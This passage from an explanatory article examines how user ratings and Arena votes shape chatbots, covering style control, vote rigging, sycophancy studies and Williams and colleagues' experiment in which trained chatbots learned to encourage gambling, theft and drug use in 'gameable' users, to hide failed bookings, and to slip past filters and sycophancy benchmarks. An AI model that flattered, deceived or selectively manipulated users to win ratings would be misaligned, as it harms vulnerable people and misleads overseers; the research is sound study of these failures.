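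In a later analysis, Arena also corrected for emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of replies from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the correction, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

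### What can't style control remove?

Style control can overcorrect. A reply that works through a maths problem step by step may be longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer it because it's right, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials, which could vary a reply's length without changing its substance.

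It also misses anything that nobody has measured and added to the formula. For example, controlling for cheerfulness doesn't catch a calm, short reply that agrees with a visitor's mistake, or one that sounds more certain than it should.

The style correction changes the ranking but not the votes. A developer that uses the corrected score to choose which model to release reduces the influence of length and formatting on that choice. But if it trains a reward model on the original votes, it has to correct for style again, or the reward model will learn to score longer replies higher.

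### What has the site changed by 2026?

The Llama 4 dispute and *The Leaderboard Illusion* both led to changes. The table compares the recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena still gives the results of private tests only to the developer |
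| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from comparisons |

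Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4, whose tested and released versions differed. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt for a public model's evaluation, but the October rules no longer include this option. Both routes into a chatbot remain open under the October rules, because Arena still shares conversation data from private tests to help developers improve their models.

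The mix of votes has changed too. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters in these chats favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both preferences in its regression, as it does for style.

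Arena has also started to rank models on evidence other than votes. In June it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The leaderboard uses signals such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval. One of its measures initially checked whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed this measure in September because it gave no credit to models that got things right the first time. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task, which a visitor comparing two replies could easily miss.

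### How many votes does it take to move a rank?

Anyone can vote, including people with an interest in the result. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated dishonest voting on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid contaminating the real ranking, and found that a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to raise a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. If 300 were enough among 1.7 million, it would take about 900 among the 5 million or more on the main text leaderboard. *Leaderboard Hacking* therefore considers smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, easier to manipulate.

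The vote-rigging study tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that other researchers have proposed requiring visitors to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious voting patterns. *Leaderboard Hacking* also suggests grouping similar prompts and counting votes by a different rule.

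A few votes can change a close ranking even when everyone votes honestly. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both of the removed votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. On MT-Bench, which uses fixed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position.

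A few hundred false votes would hardly affect a reward model trained on millions, but they could matter much more in a private test, where a candidate model may receive only about 1,000 votes. If 50 of those changed from losses to wins against evenly matched opponents, the candidate's score would rise by about 35 points, and that could easily change which version the developer releases.

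## What do ratings reward when users trust the chatbot?

Visitors to a comparison site can see at once which reply is longer or friendlier, but finding out which one is right usually takes work. People who rate replies in a chatbot app face the same problem, and those who trust the chatbot have less reason to check, so they may rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer. Ratings also reflect how a reply makes people feel, and people often prefer agreement to useful disagreement.

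### How checking changes which reply wins

Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a question, and 80% of users approve of the correct one. The wrong one sounds more certain and agrees with what most people already believe, so 90% of the users who miss the mistake approve of it. Those who notice the mistake never do. If c is the share of users who notice, then

approval of the wrong answer = 90% × (1 − c)

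If half of users notice the error, 45% approve of the wrong answer, and the correct answer has a much higher approval rate. If only 5% notice, about 86% approve of the wrong answer, which is more than approve of the correct one. The two rates are equal when about 11% of users notice. As users come to trust a chatbot and check less, the wrong answer can overtake the correct one, although neither answer has changed.

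The value of c probably depends on the subject. Someone who asks for code can run it and may see it fail within seconds, but someone who asks about a tax rule may not learn of a mistake for years. The value also depends on the reply, since some mistakes are harder to find than others.

### Can training make mistakes harder to find?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval produces mistakes that people miss. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct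 judgements, and neither group knew whether a reply came from the model before or after RLHF.

The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar answers. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them, so it rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, much like those the students tended to write. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a reply when the model was wrong both before and after RLHF.

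| Task and reward | Change in approval of all replies | Wrong replies accepted before RLHF | Wrong replies accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct replies hardly did. The evaluators remained careful. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes, and the students evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's than on the original's. According to Wen and colleagues, when the trained reading model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote convoluted code that passed the students' own tests.

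In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of them. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They corrected only one experiment, so the others remain unsettled. But the increases in the table are not reliable estimates of what ordinary preference training does. The figures from before RLHF are already high, and they should depend less on the disputed training. Evaluators with relevant experience and a financial reason to be careful accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong replies. Unlike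 these evaluators, an app user who gives a quick thumbs-up gets no bonus and is not told to look for mistakes.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The main early evidence on whether ratings reward agreement with users comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices.

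Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset, so the features captured much of what a reward model would learn.

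The team also tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. It collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive replies that agreed with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They probably made errors because they couldn't tell which reply was right. Pleasure at being agreed with can't explain the errors, because the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief.

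The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) points out that agreement is often appropriate, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The researchers used three datasets of human choices: the Anthropic dataset, one from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which came from annotators in five countries. A language model judged whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply agreed with those claims.

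| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one reply agreed with the user more than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

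The exceptions matter for chatbots that learn from their own users. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic dataset, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. On Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 points for high-stakes claims.

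This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters reward sycophancy more when they judge replies to their own prompts, as Arena voters do. It isn't a clean test, because the datasets differ in their prompts and instructions. The two replies on Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

A weak preference can have a noticeable effect after training. Winning 59% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 in the reward model's score. Using the earlier formula with β at 0.1, that lead would raise the share of agreeable replies from 10% to about 14% if user ratings had a weight of 0.1, and to about 25% at a weight of 0.3. If most of the agreement in the data is deserved, much of this increase is harmless or even useful. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on many valid claims may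 learn that agreement in general is rewarded, and then agree with invalid claims too.

### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied agreement with users' actions rather than with their factual claims. They first compared 11 language models with people. On general advice questions, people endorsed the asker's action in 39% of the cases where they took a clear position, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had ruled against the poster, and they endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature.

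The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points across the three tests, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit test, where the human rate was zero by design. In the tests on advice questions and harmful actions, the rates also exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were most of a typical model's replies.

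Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply. The first also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of affirmation. Trust was measured on a scale from 0 to 7, and everything else on seven-point scales.

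| Effect of affirmation | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |

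Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but were influenced just as much. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore gain the kind of trust that makes its next agreement more persuasive.

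### What do the experiments show about ratings, and what about harm?

Cheng and colleagues have strong evidence that people rate approval above disapproval, because they assigned the replies at random and found the same result three times. Their evidence that people prefer flattery to balanced advice is weaker, because the experiments had no balanced option. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the paper, reports that in the live chats one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to take a side before hearing the details, which a good adviser would seldom do.

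Some of the lower ratings for the disapproving chatbot may have been accurate. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, so a participant who had behaved well might fairly mark down a chatbot that condemned them. The ratings also came from paid participants who had to answer, whereas app users choose whether to give feedback. The team didn't train a model on these ratings, and their effect on a chatbot would depend on the rest of its training, as with the GPT-4o update.

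The evidence of harm doesn't depend on whether companies train on ratings. It is strongest for the imagined disputes, where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong and affirmation made participants surer that they were right. In the live chats, being less willing to apologise was a mistake only for people who owed an apology. The team measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the experiments can't show whether anyone later lost a friend or made up.

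### How did Claude's users rate such conversations?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for related harms in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using automated tools that summarise chats without showing them to researchers. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

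To see how users rated such conversations, the team classified more than 500,000 interactions that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It distinguished conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm from those in which the user's words suggested the harm had happened.

| Kind of harm | Thumbs-up rate where harm was possible | Thumbs-up rate where it seemed to have happened |
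|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements handed to the chatbot | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions handed to the chatbot | Above average | Well below average |

The team did not ask anyone to rate a reply twice, so the difference between the columns does not show the same people changing their minds. The last column includes only conversations with signs of harm, and for decisions these signs often included regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a conspiracy theory mostly still believed it, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

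Users gave higher ratings where harm was possible, but this is only a correlation. Users who seek advice about a relationship might rate any sympathetic reply generously, and the team doesn't know how they would have rated a more careful one. The team found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences in topic alone can't explain it. Its classifiers also made mistakes, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

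The share of rated conversations with this potential rose during the period, though it stayed below 10%. This may be because models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. In that case, a company that trained on all its thumbs ratings would gradually give more weight to these conversations without deciding to.

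The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. The reward model therefore didn't show the preference for disempowering replies that the raw thumbs data suggest, but it did little to reduce them either.

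### Does it help to ask later?

If people regret following bad advice, a developer could ask them for a rating after they have seen the result. In the earlier example, this would raise c, the share of users who notice the mistake. If c rises from 5% to 60%, approval of the wrong answer falls from 86% to 36%, far below approval of the correct answer.

Waiting for real results is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation*, or *RLHS* (2025), proposes simulating them. Before evaluators rate a piece of advice, they see what might happen to someone who followed it. For example, an evaluator might like a confident laptop recommendation until a simulated buyer discovers that the laptop can't run the software the buyer needs. In tests on three kinds of consultancy task and with human participants, the method led to significantly better outcomes for users than training on immediate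 ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers also found some evidence that the benefits carried over to other tasks.

A consultant's advice about a purchase is a favourable case because the result is soon clear. *RLHS* expects more difficulty when consequences unfold in several stages, and suggests simulations that adapt to the situation. The simulated future must also be realistic. If the simulator contains the same error about the laptop as the chatbot's advice, the simulated buyer will be happy with the purchase.

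Ratings given after users see how the advice turned out avoid this problem but have others. Luck affects outcomes, so some good advice will get bad ratings, though such random errors tend to cancel out. Selection bias is harder to fix, because people who had a bad experience may be more likely to come back and report it, or may stop using the chatbot.

Users don't notice some harms even later. Someone who refuses to apologise after a chatbot takes their side may lose touch with a friend and blame the friend. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings after acting on those beliefs. A delayed rating helps only if the consequences reveal the mistake and the user connects them with the advice.

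### Should developers overrule what users like?

Approval often tracks quality. Truthful replies were more likely to be preferred in the Anthropic dataset, and crowdworkers tended to prefer a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood. Chatbot Arena votes also agreed well with experts' judgements. Developers who distrusted every popular reply would lose a lot of good evidence about which explanations are clear, which code works and which drafts people can use.

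Overruling users is also paternalistic, because someone else then decides what is good for them. A person who asks for a complete message to send to a landlord may want to save time, and someone who has just been through a breakup may want sympathy before analysis. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that deferring to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful and that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues took the standard for being "in the wrong" from a Reddit community whose norms some users would reject.

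The objection is strongest for matters of taste and much weaker for facts. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants a true answer, so a high rating for a false one goes against what they wanted. A user's later regret is also their own judgement, so a developer who gives it more weight than an immediate thumbs-up isn't imposing an outside standard.

Developers can also reduce the bias without ignoring users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether the claims in a preference dataset are valid and rebalancing it, so that a preference for agreement isn't concentrated in conversations where the user needs correcting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. This made the replies it chose consistently less sycophantic.

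## Can a model learn to treat some users differently to win their approval?

Rebalancing a dataset can reduce a preference for agreement that many raters share, but a bias confined to a few users is harder to find. As in the business-plan example, a chatbot can learn to flatter only people who write like the raters who reward flattery. It could learn to give harmful encouragement just as selectively.

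### Why users are easier to single out than annotators

Paid annotators usually judge replies to other people's prompts, so nothing in the conversation identifies them. Training can exploit weaknesses that annotators have in common, but not those of one particular annotator. Users describe their jobs, worries and beliefs, and then rate the reply themselves. (Crowdworkers who chat with a model and rate its replies, as they did for Anthropic's public dataset, are in the same position as users.)

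*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) sets out the general problem. Each user has a type that affects how they rate replies. The model can't observe the type, but each message provides evidence about it. Suppose that encouraging a risky plan earns g more reward than honest advice from users who want encouragement, and l less from everyone else. If b is the probability, given the conversation so far, that the user wants encouragement, then

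expected advantage of encouragement = b × g − (1 − b) × l

Suppose encouragement raises the rating from a user who wants it by as much as it lowers the rating from a user who doesn't. Encouragement then gets a higher average rating than honest advice only when the chance that the user wants it is above 50%. If 2% of users want encouragement and the conversation contains no clues, that chance is 2% and honest advice gets the higher average rating. If the user then mentions something that is 100 times as common among people who want encouragement as among people who don't, the chance rises to 67% and encouragement gets the higher average rating. The model doesn't have to calculate this chance explicitly, because training can produce the same behaviour by reinforcing responses that got high ratings after similar messages.

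When a prompt clearly shows what kind of user wrote it, the size of that user's group matters little. The exact solution for a policy trained with a KL penalty treats each prompt separately, so the best reply to one kind of user doesn't depend on how many other users there are. A small group still supplies fewer examples to learn from.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn such strategies in training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to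 10. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

The team chose four settings in which it expected problems. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
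|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on risky acts | Getting an undecided user to go ahead, because the user then had a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
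| Politics | Agreeing with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved like this, except in some of the advice conversations, though it was already somewhat sycophantic about politics. KTO can reinforce only replies the chatbot produces, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Training could apparently build on slight differences between acceptable replies. The team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

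### When only 2% of users reward harm

Someone who asks for help with an addiction may well prefer difficult advice to encouragement, so the team repeated the therapy-style training with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those from a memory feature. These suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

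Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving other users appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. Changing only the character traits in one user's notes switched the same trained chatbot from one kind of advice to the other.

A note that describes someone as gullible makes it easy to tell whom to target, so the team also tried less obvious clues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a note about gullibility may initially make a safety-trained model more careful, so it produces fewer harmful replies for training to reinforce.

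In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages barely differed. The chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the groups after one message but could do so easily after two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it could use only the user's responses to distinguish the groups, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

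These versions show that the chatbot can find its own clues, but not that it could do so when gameable users are rare. If half of users are gameable, b starts at 50%, and even a weak clue can make encouragement worthwhile. If 2% are gameable and g equals l, a clue has to be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users to make encouragement worthwhile.

### Why standard tests missed it

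The team ran its trained chatbots on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether a user's hint changes the model's answer to a quiz question. The other measures whether the model gives kinder feedback on a poem or argument when the user claims to have written it. Even the chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

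These tests don't include notes about a dependent user who is tempted to gamble, so they never trigger the behaviour. A test on a realistic mix of users could also miss the problem, as an A/B test could, because its average would rise by only two percentage points if the chatbot harmed every gameable user and nobody else.

Harmful behaviour could spread beyond the situation where a chatbot learned it. The chatbot trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings, although it had never trained on them, and the tests missed this.

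Asking the chatbot about its principles would have been equally misleading. In one check, Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, and it said never. When given notes about a dependent user, it told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take some to get through the week. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified such advice as good for the user. But the team had used an extreme prompt to make it explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its reply.

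### Why safety data and filters did not solve it

Developers often mix safety examples into later training so that a model doesn't lose its earlier caution. The team added examples from two public collections in which people judged which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But the chatbot scored better on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

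The collections probably lacked the cues the chatbot had learned to respond to. A model can behave well on ordinary safety examples and still encourage users whose notes describe them as dependent, because the two kinds of training rarely conflict on the same prompt.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of these approaches worked best in every setting.

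In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users didn't know about the error, and once discouraged from booking, they had less reason to complain. The GPT-4o-mini filter often let these replies through, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

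GPT-4o-mini recognised harm better in the therapy-style and political conversations, and the ones it let through were much less harmful than average. Training on those borderline cases still taught the chatbot to behave harmfully. The most encouraging replies among them presumably earned the highest ratings, so each round of training could push the chatbot further in the same direction.

### How much does the experiment show about real products?

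Williams and colleagues wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Real people often rate validation highly, but that is a weaker tendency than consistently preferring encouragement to steal or take drugs.

Some of the settings are also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting risky acts led to good experiences, which the team acknowledges is implausible as a general rule. The team did not test real users because of cost and ethical problems. It cited Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators as support, but Chandna and colleagues have since disputed those results.

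The biggest difference from a commercial chatbot may be the lack of a competing reward. Meta combined its heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, but Han and colleagues still found trade-offs and reward hacking. A safety reward could prevent targeting if it outweighed the gameable users' ratings, but only for replies it scores as harmful, and it might not penalise the polite discouragement from booking.

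Meta's work on AI characters shows that context affects reward models trained on data from real users. Nie and colleagues found that their models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply. Users also gave positive ratings at different rates in different activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings from the activity rather than the quality of the reply.

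This isn't evidence of targeting, because targeting requires the reward model to score different replies highest for different users. If every reply in a romantic role-play got the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out.

### Do chatbots with memory treat people differently?

A chatbot can respond to what it knows about someone without being retrained on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users who made claims that deserved correction or qualification. The researchers measured how often the models agreed inappropriately when they had background about the user and when they didn't.

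| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 points |
| Only a long conversation with personal content | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Only a long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 points |

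The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on whether the profile matched the message.

Without any profile, the models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed less open to disagreement. They did so 34.2% of the time with the least open users and 14.0% of the time with the most open. Users who most resist correction may therefore be corrected least often. But the grader considered openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, so the scoring may explain part of the gap.

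Real conversations produced similar results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either the students' conversations or a memory profile based on them. With the profile, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In a separate test on political explanations, two of the models reflected a student's views more closely only when the models had inferred those views correctly.

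Neither study trained a model on its users' ratings, so neither shows that ratings caused the difference. Much of the effect may also not be specific to individual users. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the cases of sycophancy occurred on questions where at least three quarters of the profiles triggered it, and only 5.5% on questions where a quarter or fewer did. Personal information seems mostly to make models more agreeable in general, rather than to teach them which users to mislead.

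Models can use a person's vulnerability when they have a reason to persuade that person. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), models scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals when trying to persuade emotionally sensitive people, compared with 1.12 for resilient people. The researchers gave the models the goal of persuading someone, but training on ratings could also give a model a goal without anyone writing it down.

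### What would show targeting in a deployed chatbot?

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a method that developers could adapt. They studied customer-service assistants with a secret instruction to promote one option, such as an airline voucher instead of a larger refund. They compared messages that differed in one sentence, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more the secret instruction increased exploitation of the customer who was short of money than of the customer who wasn't.

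Among nine open models, financial strain added 10.4 percentage points to the effect of the instruction, and distress added 6.7 points. Having nobody to ask for advice made no difference, and the assistants exploited customers' lack of knowledge less than its opposite. Because the instruction came from the business running the assistant, these figures say nothing about training on ratings, but the same comparison works if training replaces the instruction:

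targeting = (change in harm to vulnerable users) − (change in harm to other users)

Targeting is the change in the rate of harm to vulnerable users minus the change for other users, when a model is trained with user ratings instead of without them. A developer can measure it by comparing two models that are otherwise identical. Suppose the model trained without ratings encourages a risky plan in 10% of conversations with either group, and the model trained with ratings does so in 15% of conversations with vulnerable users and 10% with others. Targeting is then 5 percentage points, and the developer would need about 1,250 conversations for each combination of model and user group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

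The developer would also have to choose the right clues, since a test for gullibility would miss a chatbot that had learned to target people who like red. Real conversations could supply clues that nobody thought to test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next reply and measures how often it misbehaves. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

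This method retains the details that users reveal, but the published results are averages over all users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and one conversation in a thousand gives the chatbot an opportunity to encourage something harmful. If it always does so with gameable users, 20 conversations in a million are affected, which is below the team's threshold of about 30 in a million for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. To find such targeting, OpenAI would have to look more closely at conversations where it could occur and compare rates between groups of users.

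Another OpenAI method looks for conversations where the user's mood worsens. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. But the method may miss users who are delighted with harmful encouragement, like the Claude users who gave high ratings after acting on false beliefs.

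Exploitation can also be hard to identify from individual replies. Classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained to distinguish it from ordinary sales talk were right 79% of the time, and did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

A clear difference in how a chatbot treats two groups of users would not prove that ratings caused it, because a memory feature or a hidden instruction could have the same effect. Outsiders can send matched messages to successive public versions of a chatbot, but those versions usually differ in many ways. Only the developer can train two versions that differ solely in the use of ratings, and check whether the users who received more harmful encouragement had also rated it highly.

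## Can hostile users change a model through their feedback?

The gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rewarded harmful replies because they liked those replies. Other people deliberately try to make a chatbot behave badly, for fun or profit. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages.

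### What did Tay learn?

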